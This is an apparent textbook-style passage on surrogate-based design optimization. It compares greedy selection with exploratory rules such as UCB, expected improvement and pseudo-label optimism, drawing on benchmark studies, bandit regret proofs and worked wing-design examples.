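The largest difference was on the RTX 5080. If both methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The first stage made no difference on two of the five processors, and Lysenstøen recommends it only for small budgets in spaces where many designs fail.

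## When greedy selection is good enough

A false low does harm only if the underestimated design is better than the campaign's final one, and even then the loss can be tiny. If engineers settle on a wing with a lift-to-drag ratio of 31 and miss one that would reach 31.2, they lose 0.2, which may be smaller than the error in the simulation.

Many of the traps described so far come from examples that researchers built to show how greedy selection fails, or from a handful of campaigns. On ordinary test problems, greedy selection often does as well as rules that deliberately explore, and sometimes better.

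### Many near-best designs

The more near-best designs a space contains, the less likely the surrogate is to hide all of them. Suppose it hides each one independently with 90% probability. If the space has only one such design, a campaign misses it 90% of the time. If the space has 50, the campaign misses all of them only 0.5% of the time.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the surrogate's errors are independent. Yeh's surrogate may have underrated a whole corner of the design space because of one bad result there. If all 50 designs are in a corner like that, one error hides them all. A campaign's protection therefore depends on how many separate regions contain good designs.

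Good designs can also be easy to find even when they are scarce. Azzouzi, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Search Approaches to Discover Donor Molecules*, searched for molecules to use in plastic solar cells. Each molecule is a chain of six building blocks chosen from 274, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A quantum-chemistry calculation scores each molecule on three optical and electronic properties, and a score above zero means the molecule roughly meets the targets.

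Azzouzi and colleagues conclude that suitable molecules "are not rare", but their random searches of the full space found none among 4,123 new molecules. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,400 molecules in that space are suitable. In the guided searches, between 20% and 86% of the new molecules scored above zero. Molecules with more than two building blocks from a family with three fused rings scored above zero on average. A surrogate that has learned this pattern can find many suitable molecules without exploration.

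### Exploration that nobody planned

A greedy campaign can explore by accident. A measurement error can move the top-ranked design down the list, as in the six-design example, and varied contexts can remove the decoys from linear problems. Retraining a poor surrogate also causes exploration, because each new result changes its predictions a lot and moves its top design to another part of the space.

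In *Greed is Good*, De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2021) found signs that greedy selection can be good enough. They compared nine search methods on ten standard test functions with 1 to 10 variables, and on three applied tasks. Each run had 250 measurements, including two per variable at the start. They repeated each run 51 times. Most methods used a Gaussian process, refitted after every measurement.

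They also tested two mostly greedy rules, which measure the design the surrogate predicts is best 90% of the time. The rest of the time, one rule picks a design at random from the whole space, and the other picks at random from the designs with the best trade-offs between a high prediction and high uncertainty.

None of the three standard exploratory rules had the best median result on any of the ten test functions. The mostly greedy rules did well across all of them, particularly those with more variables, and pure greedy selection was competitive on most of the larger problems. The table shows the median final results for some of the tasks, where lower is better.

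| Task | Variables | Pure greedy | Greedy with 10% random picks | Expected improvement | Mean plus exploration bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WangFreitas function | 1 | 2.00 | <0.0001 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cosines function | 2 | 0.41 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Branin function | 2 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| One robot pushing an object to a target | 4 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.186 | 0.370 |
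| Two robots pushing objects | 8 | 2.89 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 2.91 |
| Shape of a pipe | 10 | 0.0840 | 0.0849 | 0.0842 | 0.0855 |

Results on the pipe and single-robot tasks support greedy selection. On the pipe task, where a flow simulation measures pressure loss, pure greedy selection was statistically tied with the best method. With one robot, it ended about seven times closer to the target than expected improvement, a rule that scores each design by how much it should beat the best result so far. With two robots, every method was still far from the optimum after 250 measurements, and the best-performing method always picked at random among the best trade-offs.

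De Ath and colleagues think that when a problem has many variables, the surrogate is so inaccurate that choosing the point it predicts to be best involves some exploration. One of their checks supports this, because changing the share of random picks made very little difference on the larger log-transformed functions, as it would if the search were already partly random.

Greedy selection also looked better because the rule with an exploration bonus performed poorly. The bonus followed a schedule, taken from a convergence proof, that makes it larger when there are more variables, and De Ath and colleagues suspect that this led to too much exploration. On one function with ten variables, the rule's median distance from the optimum was 14.5, hardly better than the 15.1 of designs spread evenly over the space without a surrogate. A smaller bonus might have done much better, but an engineer starting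 a new campaign has no reliable way to choose its size.

The clearest failure is on WangFreitas, a function that is flat except for a broad peak of height 2 and a very narrow peak of height 4. Greedy selection settled on the broad peak, but so did expected improvement and the exploration bonus, which are designed to explore. The fitted Gaussian process can be overconfident about the flat region, so these rules assigned little value to sampling there.

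### Thirty-two measurements on artificial worlds

In a direct comparison from 2026, greedy selection came close to the best exploratory rules in one experiment and fell well behind them in another. Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026), in *Online Surrogate Repair*, tested which measurements most improve a surrogate that an optimizer will search. They generated 40 artificial "worlds", each a fixed formula that turns a table row of mixed settings into one value. The surrogates were TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, neural networks that take past measurements as input and need no retraining when a new one arrives.

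Each surrogate began with 100 or 1,000 measured designs, and a selection rule then added 32 more. Feng and colleagues searched for the design that the updated surrogate scored highest and compared its true value with the best value they could find in the world. Regret is the gap between these two values divided by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the world's values. The average regret before the extra measurements was 0.97.

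| Rule for the 32 measurements | Reduction in regret | Reduction in average prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper quantile (the value a design has a 10% chance of exceeding) | 0.424 | −0.0002 |
| Expected improvement | 0.409 | 0.0011 |
| Greedy | 0.387 | −0.0017 |
| Largest uncertainty for 16, then greedy for 16 | 0.307 | 0.0013 |
| Largest uncertainty | 0.063 | 0.0046 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.0045 |

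Greedy selection achieved 91% of the upper-quantile rule's reduction. It beat that rule in one of the four combinations of surrogate and starting data, though expected improvement narrowly beat it in all four. Feng and colleagues report no margins of error for these averages, so the small gaps between the best rules could be due to chance.

The gap between greedy selection and random measurement is much larger. Random measurements improved the surrogate's average accuracy, but they rarely tested the few designs whose falsely high predictions were misleading the optimizer. Greedy selection targeted those designs, although the surrogate's average accuracy got slightly worse.

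This measure suits greedy selection because it rewards correcting overestimates. Replacing a terrible top choice with a decent one lowers regret a lot, even if the surrogate still underrates something better. The best rule still left an average regret of 0.54. Some of that may come from false highs that 32 measurements were too few to correct and some from false lows, but the averages don't separate the two.

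### The same rules in a longer search

Feng and colleagues then used the rules in a full campaign on 20 new worlds with 14 to 22 variables. An AI agent based on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed designs for 200 rounds, guided by a surrogate that started with 1,000 measured designs. At 32 evenly spaced rounds, the selection rule picked one of the agent's past proposals to measure. Regret here depends on the best design the campaign had measured.

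| Rule | Final regret (95% confidence interval) | Average distance between successive picks | New records per world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected improvement | 0.055 (0.030 to 0.084) | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| Upper quantile | 0.060 (0.034 to 0.089) | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Greedy | 0.098 (0.070 to 0.126) | 0.08 | 6.1 |
| Coverage of the space | 0.117 (0.089 to 0.147) | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| No extra measurements | 0.143 (0.116 to 0.173) | | |

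Relative to the average distance between the starting designs, greedy selection moved less than a quarter as far between measurements as expected improvement did, and it removed only about half as much regret. It also set the most new records, probably through small gains in one neighbourhood, so a steady run of improvements is poor evidence that a campaign is exploring enough. Feng and colleagues point out that these distances show an association and do not prove a cause. The coverage rule moved furthest of all but did worse than greedy selection.

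The intervals for greedy selection and expected improvement overlap slightly, and 20 worlds is a small sample. But the gap is large in practice. In a separate run on the same worlds, expected improvement reached a regret of 0.092 with only 8 measurements, slightly better than greedy selection with 32.

Feng and colleagues did not test greedy selection with noisy measurements, so they have no evidence on whether noise would have helped it.

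A further test used MADE, a benchmark in which an agent proposes crystal structures and a detailed physics model checks their stability. Over 100 rounds with 10 measurements, the best material found by expected improvement scored 128 on average, compared with 108 for the upper-quantile rule. Measuring the agent's current proposal at regular intervals gave 78, almost the same as the 79 from a surrogate that never received an update. This rule differs slightly from greedy selection because the agent doesn't always choose the surrogate's top design, but it has the same weakness of spending every measurement on designs the search already favours.

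In larger runs on MADE, a method that measured the agent's proposal every round needed six to seven times as many measurements to match the discoveries of a method that used expected improvement. This is weaker evidence against greedy selection, because the expected improvement method also ran many more rounds of search per measurement.

### Why more variables did not help here

De Ath and colleagues found that greedy selection becomes more competitive as the number of variables rises, yet it fell behind in Feng's worlds, which have more variables than any problem De Ath's team tested. The amount of starting data probably explains much of this. In De Ath's study, a search with ten variables began with 20 measurements, so its surrogate was crude and the point it predicted to be best could move a long way after each result. Feng's surrogates began with 1,000 measurements, and one more result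 barely moved that point.

If that explanation is right, a greedy campaign explores less by accident as its surrogate improves. A better surrogate helps the campaign find good designs quickly, but also makes it more likely to stay near them. Neither study varied the amount of starting data in a way that would test this for a full campaign.

### Solar cells and droplets

Azzouzi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. Their greedy search bred new molecules from the best ones so far and measured the offspring with the highest predicted score. They compared it with an evolutionary search that had no surrogate and with three versions of Bayesian optimization, each using a different molecular representation for its surrogate. They ran each method on the full space twice, adding the results of the first set of runs to the greedy surrogate's training data before the second.

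| Method | New molecules, both sets | Share scoring above zero in each set | Better than every starting molecule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 1,759 | 54%, 86% | 2 |
| Bayesian, learned description | 2,937 | 69%, 54% | 12 |
| Bayesian, general chemical description | 3,948 | 20%, 31% | 21 |
| Bayesian, properties of the building blocks | 5,667 | 60%, 50% | 3 |
| Evolutionary, no surrogate | 5,251 | 32%, 32% | 8 |

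Greedy selection was good at finding more molecules of a kind that already worked, but it beat the best known molecule only about once per 1,000 new molecules, compared with about five times for Bayesian optimization with the general description. Bayesian optimization using the building blocks' properties did worse than greedy selection, at about 0.5 per 1,000, so accounting for uncertainty didn't guarantee better discoveries. Azzouzi and colleagues blame the surrogates' inability to predict molecules outside their training data. The greedy surrogate also wasn't retrained during a run, so the comparison probably understates what greedy selection with regular retraining could do.

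Finding a design that reaches a specified value is easier than finding the best possible design. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) studied this for devices that make tiny droplets or liposomes, which are small capsules with walls of fat molecules. The study used only six public tables of past experiments. In each of 107 tests, it hid the results for one group of experiments, such as those on a particular device, and counted how many of them the loop had to reveal before it found one within 10% of a target value.

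The policy that began proposing designs immediately and updated the surrogate after every result took 2.80 measurements on average, compared with 3.31 for the reference policy. No proposal rule that used the surrogate's uncertainty did better. On harder targets with a 3% tolerance, the same approach took 5.72 measurements, compared with 11.35 for random proposals.

Many combinations of flow rate and channel size can produce the same droplet, so underrating or overrating one hardly matters if another will work. A search that ends after three or four measurements also has little time to benefit from exploration. The task was easier still because the loop could choose only from experiments already in the tables. The result does not support using greedy selection to search for record performance.

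### Conditions that favour greedy selection

Greedy selection is reasonable when good designs lie in several separate regions, when any design above a threshold will do, or when the budget allows only a few measurements. It is also reasonable when the surrogate is so crude that its top-ranked design keeps changing, though you can't rely on that for long. Greedy selection is riskier when peaks are narrow and isolated or when simulations are exact. It is also riskier when the design will be produced for years, because every unit repeats any small shortfall.

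The choice of selection rule matters less when the best designs never become candidates. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits a search's regret into two parts. One is the gap between the best possible design and the best one the generator can currently propose, and the other is the gap between that proposal and the design the search picks. If the best possible molecule scores 100, the best one the generator can propose scores 80, and the search picks one that scores 75, a better selection rule can recover at most 5 of the 25 lost points.

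Their own system combines a language model that proposes designs with a Gaussian process that helps select them. On a multi-objective task of designing small molecules to act on the cancer-related protein KRAS G12D, it scored 63.1% higher than Bayesian optimization alone and 62.4% higher than the language model alone. These figures show the value of combining a good generator with a surrogate, but they don't compare greedy selection with exploration.

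### What a short benchmark can miss

Greedy selection can do better on a short benchmark even if it does worse in the long run, because exploration lowers the success rate at first and raises it later. In the earlier example with two options, one learner in five got stuck, and greedy selection lost an average of at least 0.02 successes per test. If another rule never got stuck but gave up 6 successes while exploring, the two would break even after 300 tests at that rate, so greedy selection would still be ahead on a benchmark of 250 tests.

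In the solar-cell study, which used a test set of 30,000 molecules with known scores, greedy search reliably found one of the best 30 in fewer than 100 rounds. Bayesian optimization with the learned description needed about 300 rounds to do the same. Both were well ahead of random search at 400 rounds, where the main comparison ended. When Azzouzi and colleagues extended the runs to 800 rounds, random search overtook all the surrogate-based methods after about 700.

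The guided searches seem to have stalled. By round 700, a random search has measured 750 molecules, including its starting sample of 50, which gives it an even chance of having found one of the best 28. The greedy search's best molecule had ranked about 28th since round 100. Azzouzi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the surrogates' preference for building blocks that were common in the data. The reversal also depends on the small test set, since random search found nothing useful in the full space.

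Reporting only the median of repeated runs can also hide failures. If greedy selection gets stuck in 20 of 51 runs, the median run is still a success. A table of medians reveals the problem only when about half of the runs get stuck. This happened on the Cosines function, where a median of 0.41 means that at least half of the greedy runs ended at least that far from the optimum. De Ath and colleagues also plot the spread of their results, which makes such failures easier to see.

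A short benchmark can show that greedy selection does worse than exploration if exploration improves results quickly enough, as Feng's did with 32 measurements. If greedy selection does well over 32 measurements, that is weak evidence that it would do well over 320. A better test would use longer runs on problems with known optima and count how many stop improving before they reach the optimum. But 32 measurements is the right length for a benchmark if the laboratory can make only 32.

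## Optimism in the face of uncertainty

A campaign with a large budget, or one whose best designs are few and isolated, needs a rule that makes the optimizer explore deliberately. The best-known principle for this is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The optimizer scores each uncertain design as if it were as good as the data allow, then measures the design with the highest score.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the principle in two steps. The learner first identifies every version of the world consistent with the data, then acts as if the most favourable one were true.

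The earlier decoy example with two models shows how optimism differs from greedy selection. Both models predict 1 for B, but Model 1 predicts 2 for A and Model 2 predicts 0.5. Greedy selection can give up on A after one unlucky result. An optimistic learner keeps measuring A while Model 1 is plausible, because Model 1's best predicted value is higher. If Model 2 is true, A keeps returning about 0.5, and the learner soon rejects Model 1 and moves to B. If Model 1 is true, the learner abandons A only if the results are bad enough to make Model 1 look implausible, which is rare if the learner requires strong enough evidence to reject a model.

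Optimism works because of the asymmetry in error correction. Optimistic scoring deliberately overrates uncertain designs, so the loop measures them and replaces the guesses with results. The drawback is that some measurements go to designs that turn out to be ordinary.

### A blocked path and a new shortcut

Two mazes from a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, show both kinds of error. In each maze, an agent earns a reward each time it reaches a goal square, then starts again. It is a Dyna agent, Richard Sutton's term for a program that learns a model of its surroundings as it acts and uses that model to plan. Apart from occasional random moves, it takes the route its model predicts is best.

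In the blocking maze, the shortest route passes to the right of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters close that route and open a longer one on the left. The agent's model still predicts that the old route works, so the agent tries it, runs into the barrier and updates the model. It earns no reward while it wanders behind the barrier, and then it finds the new route.

In the shortcut maze, the best route passes to the left of the barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shorter route on the right and leave the old one open. The agent's model still predicts that the right side is blocked, and every trip along the left turns out as predicted. The agent never switches to the shortcut in the remaining 3,000 steps. More planning doesn't help, because the agent plans with the same wrong model. Random moves are also unlikely to help, since the agent would have to make many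 in a row in the right direction.

The remedy is a bonus for moves that the agent hasn't tried for a long time. If the model predicts a reward *r* for a move, and the agent last made that move τ steps ago, the agent plans as if the reward were

*r* + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, a move untried for 2,500 steps gets a bonus of 0.05. The bonuses add up along a route, so the agent can plan a long trip just to test a series of neglected moves.

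The agent with the bonus found the shortcut, and it also did better in the blocking maze. In the shortcut maze, though, its lead over the ordinary agent narrowed slightly before the shortcut opened, probably because the bonus kept it testing moves whose results hadn't changed.

This bonus grows with time because a maze can change. A wing's true value is fixed, so in a design campaign the bonus can depend instead on the uncertainty about each design.

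### How large the bonus must be

The six-design example shows how the size of the bonus matters. Suppose every unmeasured design gets the same bonus, and a measured design scores exactly its measured value.

| Design | Predicted value | True value | Score with a bonus of 3 | Score with a bonus of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
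| D | 7 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

With a bonus of 5, the campaign measures A, D, B and E and gets 5, 4, 6 and 7. C's score of 8 is now the highest, so the campaign measures C and finds 9. F scores only 6, so the campaign settles on C without measuring F.

With a bonus of 3, the campaign measures the same four designs, but C's score of 6 is below E's measured 7, so the campaign settles on E with a regret of 2. This is still better than greedy selection, which settled on B with a regret of 3.

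The thresholds follow from the same comparison.

- To reach E, the bonus must lift its prediction of 5 above B's 6, so it must exceed 1.
- To reach C, the bonus must lift its prediction of 3 above E's 7, so it must exceed 4.
- Above 8, the bonus lifts F's prediction of 1 above C's 9, and the campaign wastes a measurement on F.

For the general case, let *f* be the true value of the best design, *p* its prediction, *b* its bonus and *v* the best measured value. If the campaign settles without measuring the best design, that design's score can't be higher than *v*, so *p* + *b* ≤ *v*. Subtracting both sides from *f* gives

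*f* − *v* ≤ (*f* − *p*) − *b*

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the best design is underestimated, minus its bonus. If the bonus is at least as large as the underestimate, the campaign always finds the best design. For C, a bonus of 6 would guarantee this whatever the other designs were worth, but a bonus just above 4 is enough here because the best alternative is worth only 7.

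Only the best design needs a large enough bonus, but nobody knows in advance which design that is. Giving every design the same bonus only makes the campaign continue for longer before it settles, without changing the order in which it measures new designs.

A bonus that varies with uncertainty can change the order of the designs. Suppose the surrogate's uncertainty is high for C, which gets a bonus of 7, and low for the others, which get 0.5. C then scores 10 and A scores 8.5, so the campaign measures C, the best design, first. If C got 0.5 and the others got 7, the campaign would measure all five other designs and still miss C, so a poor uncertainty estimate can be worse than a flat bonus.

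### Upper confidence bounds

When measurements are noisy, each option's estimated value needs a bonus that reflects how far off the estimate could be. The bonus is usually chosen so that the sum is an upper confidence bound (UCB), a value that the option's true mean is unlikely to exceed.

Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the idea to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins, who also proved a minimum amount of exploration that a good rule must do. Suppose the results are normal with standard deviation σ, and an option is Δ worse than the best. Any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of the number of tests, on every such problem, must eventually test that option about 2σ² ln *T*/Δ² times in *T* tests. Halving the gap quadruples this number, so close competitors take many tests to rule out.

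In Lai and Robbins's method, the learner goes through the options in turn and compares each one's upper bound with the current leader's average. In 1987, Lai simplified this to a single score per option, so the learner just picks the option with the highest score. According to Ren and Zhang, the machine-learning papers that later developed similar scores did not at first cite Lai's work.

The most familiar version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It assumes that every result is between 0 and 1. The learner tests each option once, then always picks the option with the highest value of

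average result + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of tests so far and *n* is the number of tests of that option. The bonus shrinks when the learner tests the option and rises slowly when it tests something else.

In the earlier example of a permanently stuck learner, option 1, the better one, fails its first test and option 2 passes, so greedy selection never returns to option 1. The table gives the UCB1 scores when option 2 passes every test, the case that makes option 1 wait longest for another test.

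| Tests so far | Score of option 1 | Score of option 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The learner tries option 1 a second time by the seventh test. If the option fails again, its bonus falls and the learner waits longer before trying it a third time. But the logarithm keeps rising without limit, so the learner never abandons the option.

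### Why UCB1 recovers from bad luck

Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's regret grows only logarithmically. The proof counts how often the learner can pick an option that is Δ worse than the best. Whenever it does, at least one of these statements must be true:

- The best option's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The worse option's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus.
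- The worse option's bonus is larger than Δ/2.

If all three were false, the best option's score would be above its true mean. The worse option's score would be below its own true mean plus twice its bonus. That sum is at most its true mean plus Δ, which equals the best option's true mean. The learner would therefore have picked the best option.

A large bonus can explain the mistake only while *n* is less than 8 ln *t*/Δ², because otherwise the bonus √(2 ln *t*/*n*) is at most Δ/2.

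The other two statements each require an average to miss its true mean by at least the bonus, which is large enough to make this rare. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that the average of *n* results misses its true mean by *a* or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2*na*²), which equals *t*⁻⁴ when *a* is the bonus. Adding these probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of results gives at most π²/3, or about 3.3.

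The expected number of tests of the worse option is therefore at most

8 ln *T*/Δ² + 1 + π²/3

Each of these tests loses Δ, so multiplying by Δ and adding up over all the worse options gives the limit on regret.

The guarantee is weak for short campaigns. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 tests, it allows about 7,370 tests of the worse option, while choosing by coin flip would average 5,000. In the stuck-learner example, greedy selection loses at least 0.02 per test on average, and UCB1's guaranteed limit on average loss falls below 0.02 only after about 43,000 tests.

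Much of this weakness comes from the proof. Ren and Zhang note that the constant 8 could be as low as ½ for scores of this form. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a slightly smaller bonus, √(3 ln *t*/(2*n*)), which reduces the 8 to 6. Ren and Zhang also prove a much tighter limit on regret for normally distributed results when the learner knows the number of tests in advance. With a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 tests, the limit is about 56, compared with about 737 from the UCB1 formula.

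### Scores from a Gaussian process

UCB1 requires at least one test of every option, which is impossible in a space with billions of designs. With a Gaussian process, which also covers unmeasured designs, the corresponding score is

predicted mean + κ × predicted standard deviation

Researchers call this rule GP-UCB. Here κ sets the amount of optimism, and κ = 0 is greedy selection.

An alternative is expected improvement, which Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Expected Improvement Algorithms in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, trace to a 1975 paper by Močkus. It scores a design by the average amount by which it should beat the best value so far, and a design that falls short counts as zero. If *u* is the predicted mean minus the best value so far, and σ is the predicted standard deviation, the formula is

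expected improvement = *u* Φ(*u*/σ) + σ φ(*u*/σ)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and φ is the height of its curve there. If σ is zero, the expected improvement is *u* or zero, whichever is larger.

Expected improvement averages over all possible values, so it isn't optimistic in the strict sense. But because shortfalls count as zero, a wider spread of possible values raises the score. This is reasonable in a campaign, since the engineers can go back to the best design they have measured.

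The first section's wing example shows how the rules differ. The prior has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and one exact measurement has returned 28.

| Correlation with the measured wing | Greedy score | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the wing itself) | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 0.21 |
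| 0.1 | 20.8 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 32.7 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 0.03 |

Greedy selection would measure the same wing again. With κ = 1 or expected improvement, the next wing measured is very similar, and with κ = 2 or 3 it is only half as similar.

If wings with every correlation are available, GP-UCB prefers the one with correlation

*r* = (*y* − *m*) / √((*y* − *m*)² + κ²*s*²)

when the measured value *y* is above the prior mean *m*, with *s* as the prior standard deviation. This gives 0.89 for κ = 1, 0.71 for κ = 2 and 0.55 for κ = 3. A better result also keeps the next measurement closer. After a result equal to the prior mean, the rule prefers a wing that has nothing in common with the measured one.

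The proofs for these rules need more optimism than the plain formulas contain. Tran-The and colleagues proved that expected improvement converges with noisy measurements, but only after multiplying the standard deviation by a factor that grows during the campaign. For the Matérn kernels, a common family with an adjustable smoothness ν, their basic version has sublinear regret only if 2ν is larger than the number of variables. With the popular choice ν = 2.5, this condition holds for at most four variables.

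A refined version, which splits the space into smaller boxes as data accumulates, has sublinear regret for any ν above 1. But with 38 variables and ν = 2.5, the bound on its regret grows as *T*^0.986, almost in proportion to the number of measurements *T*. Halving the bound on average regret would take about 10²¹ times as many measurements. Engineers who use these rules on wings are relying on experience with them rather than on the proofs.

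### Lending to applicants the model would reject

Ordinary neural networks, unlike Gaussian processes, do not produce estimates of their own uncertainty. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adds optimism to a neural network through its training data.

In their problem, a lender accepts or rejects loan applicants as they arrive. A repaid loan earns 1, an unpaid loan loses 1 and a rejection earns 0. The lender learns whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan, so defaults correct wrong acceptances but nothing corrects wrong rejections.

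Their method, Pseudo-Label Optimism (PLOT), accepts the whole first batch of applicants. After that, it handles each batch in five steps.

1. Train a base model on the real outcomes of all the loans so far.
2. Use the base model to find the applicants it would reject, and pick some of them at random.
3. Copy the model and train the copy on the same data plus the picked applicants, labelled as if they had repaid. These invented outcomes are the pseudo-labels.
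4. Accept every applicant in the batch whom the copy predicts to be at least 50% likely to repay.
5. Discard the pseudo-labels and add the real outcomes of the accepted loans to the data.

The copy's prediction therefore shows whether the existing data outweigh one favourable guess. They don't for an unfamiliar type of applicant, so the lender makes the loan, but for a type with many past defaults, the pseudo-label barely changes the prediction.

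Suppose a lender's model simply predicts the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. If *D* out of *A* borrowers repaid, adding *W* pseudo-labels of repayment changes the share from *D*/*A* to (*D* + *W*)/(*A* + *W*). If the lender accepts applicants when this share is at least one half, it keeps lending as long as defaults outnumber repayments by no more than *W*. With *W* = 1, the lender accepts a new type of applicant, continues if the first one defaults, and stops if the second does too.

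With a fixed amount of optimism, this lender can still permanently reject a type of applicant that usually repays. Suppose a type repays 60% of the time. The lender stops accepting it forever once defaults lead repayments by *W* + 1, which happens with probability (0.4/0.6) to the power *W* + 1. That is 67% for *W* = 0, 44% for *W* = 1 and 1.2% for *W* = 10. The risk disappears only if *W* keeps growing, as the logarithm does in UCB1. A real neural network may do better than this lender because it also learns from other types of applicants.

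Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT with a weight of 1 on three public datasets, none of which contained loans. Depending on the dataset, the network had to accept people with incomes above $50,000, people who responded to a bank's marketing campaign, or images of the digit 5. They averaged five runs, each with 2,000 batches of 32 examples, and measured regret against a model trained on the whole dataset.

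PLOT had the lowest regret on the digit images and was competitive on the other two datasets. The rival methods were greedy selection, greedy selection with a shrinking share of random acceptances, and NeuralUCB, which adds an uncertainty bonus to a neural network's predictions. PLOT's results also varied less between runs than those of greedy selection and NeuralUCB. Among cases the base model rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one. Random acceptance would have accepted both at the same rate, so the pseudo-labels did more than add random trials.

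Pacchiano and colleagues also state a theorem that PLOT's regret grows at most logarithmically. It assumes that:

- applicants are independent draws from a population that doesn't change;
- repayment probabilities vary smoothly with the applicants' features, and the model can represent them;
- no applicant is close to a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender knows how wide the gap is.

For example, a gap of 0.1 on the model's internal scale would mean that no applicant has a repayment probability between 47.5% and 52.5%. Such a gap is unlikely among real applicants.

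The theorem's formula for the pseudo-label weight also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it always gives the pseudo-labels enough weight to raise the share of positive labels near an applicant above one half, so the lender would accept every applicant. The formula needs to be corrected before it is used to set the weight.

Accepting every applicant is perfectly optimistic, so optimism alone isn't enough. Pacchiano and colleagues show with a general argument that an optimistic lender's regret is at most twice the total amount by which it overestimates the repayment probabilities of the applicants it accepts. The overestimates must therefore shrink as data accumulates. Optimistic mistakes also hurt the lender more than they hurt most design campaigns, because each one is an unpaid loan rather than a disappointing test.

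### Pessimism for the final choice

Optimism helps only if somebody measures the chosen design and can act on the result. At the end of a campaign, an engineer may have to build a design that nobody has measured. Because of the optimizer's curse, that design's predicted performance is likely to be too high, and the design goes into production with the error uncorrected.

The engineer can protect against this by ranking designs by their lower confidence bounds. A design's true L/D is unlikely to fall below this bound. Suppose wing P has a predicted L/D of 34 with a standard deviation of 3, and wing Q has one of 32 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bounds in the table are two standard deviations from the prediction.

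| Wing | Lower bound | Prediction | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 28 | 34 | 40 |
| Q | 31 | 32 | 33 |

An optimistic rule would measure P next because it might reach 40, while a pessimistic rule would build Q because it is unlikely to fall below 31.

Each rule limits the regret, but in a different way. Suppose all the true values lie within their bounds.

- With optimism, the chosen design's upper bound is at least as high as the best design's upper bound, which is at least the best design's true value. The chosen design's true value is at least its own lower bound. The regret is therefore at most the distance between the chosen design's two bounds, a fact that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses to explain why UCB works.
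- With pessimism, the chosen design's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best design's lower bound. The regret is therefore at most the distance between the best design's true value and that design's lower bound.

An optimistic choice can fall far short of the best design if the chosen design is very uncertain, but measuring that design narrows its bounds, so the same mistake can't continue for long. A pessimistic choice does well if the surrogate's bounds on the best design are already narrow. But it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other designs, so a campaign that was pessimistic in every round would tend to return to familiar designs and leave its false lows uncorrected.

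Pessimism can also be a disadvantage when choosing the final design. If the surrogate's predictions are right on average, even for the designs that the search selects, P is better than Q by an average of 2, and an engineer who cares only about average performance should build P. Pessimism makes more sense if selection has inflated the raw predictions, or if the harm from a bad wing would outweigh the benefit of a good one.

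If the budget allows one more measurement, the engineer can avoid both risks by measuring P first and building Q if P turns out worse. If the predictions are right, this gives an expected L/D of about 34.5, which is higher than building either wing straight away would give.

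## What optimism needs from the uncertainty estimate

As the six-design example showed, an exploration bonus uncovers an underrated design only if it is large enough. With a Gaussian process, the bonus is based on the predicted standard deviation, which depends on the kernel. Most software estimates the kernel's settings from the measurements so far, which the optimizer chose. The predicted standard deviation can therefore be small in a region where the surrogate is wrong, and the optimizer then never chooses the measurement that would expose the error.

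### A scale estimate that shrinks too fast

*Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) studies expected improvement with a Gaussian process surrogate and exact measurements. It proves that the search converges on the best value if the kernel stays fixed and the function is about as smooth as the surrogate's predictions.

In practice, software usually estimates the prior standard deviation *s* from the data. The standard estimate is

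*s*² = *Q*/*n*

where *n* is the number of measurements and *Q* is a sum of squared surprises. Each surprise is a result minus the prediction made just before it, divided by the standard deviation that the surrogate would have given if *s* were 1.

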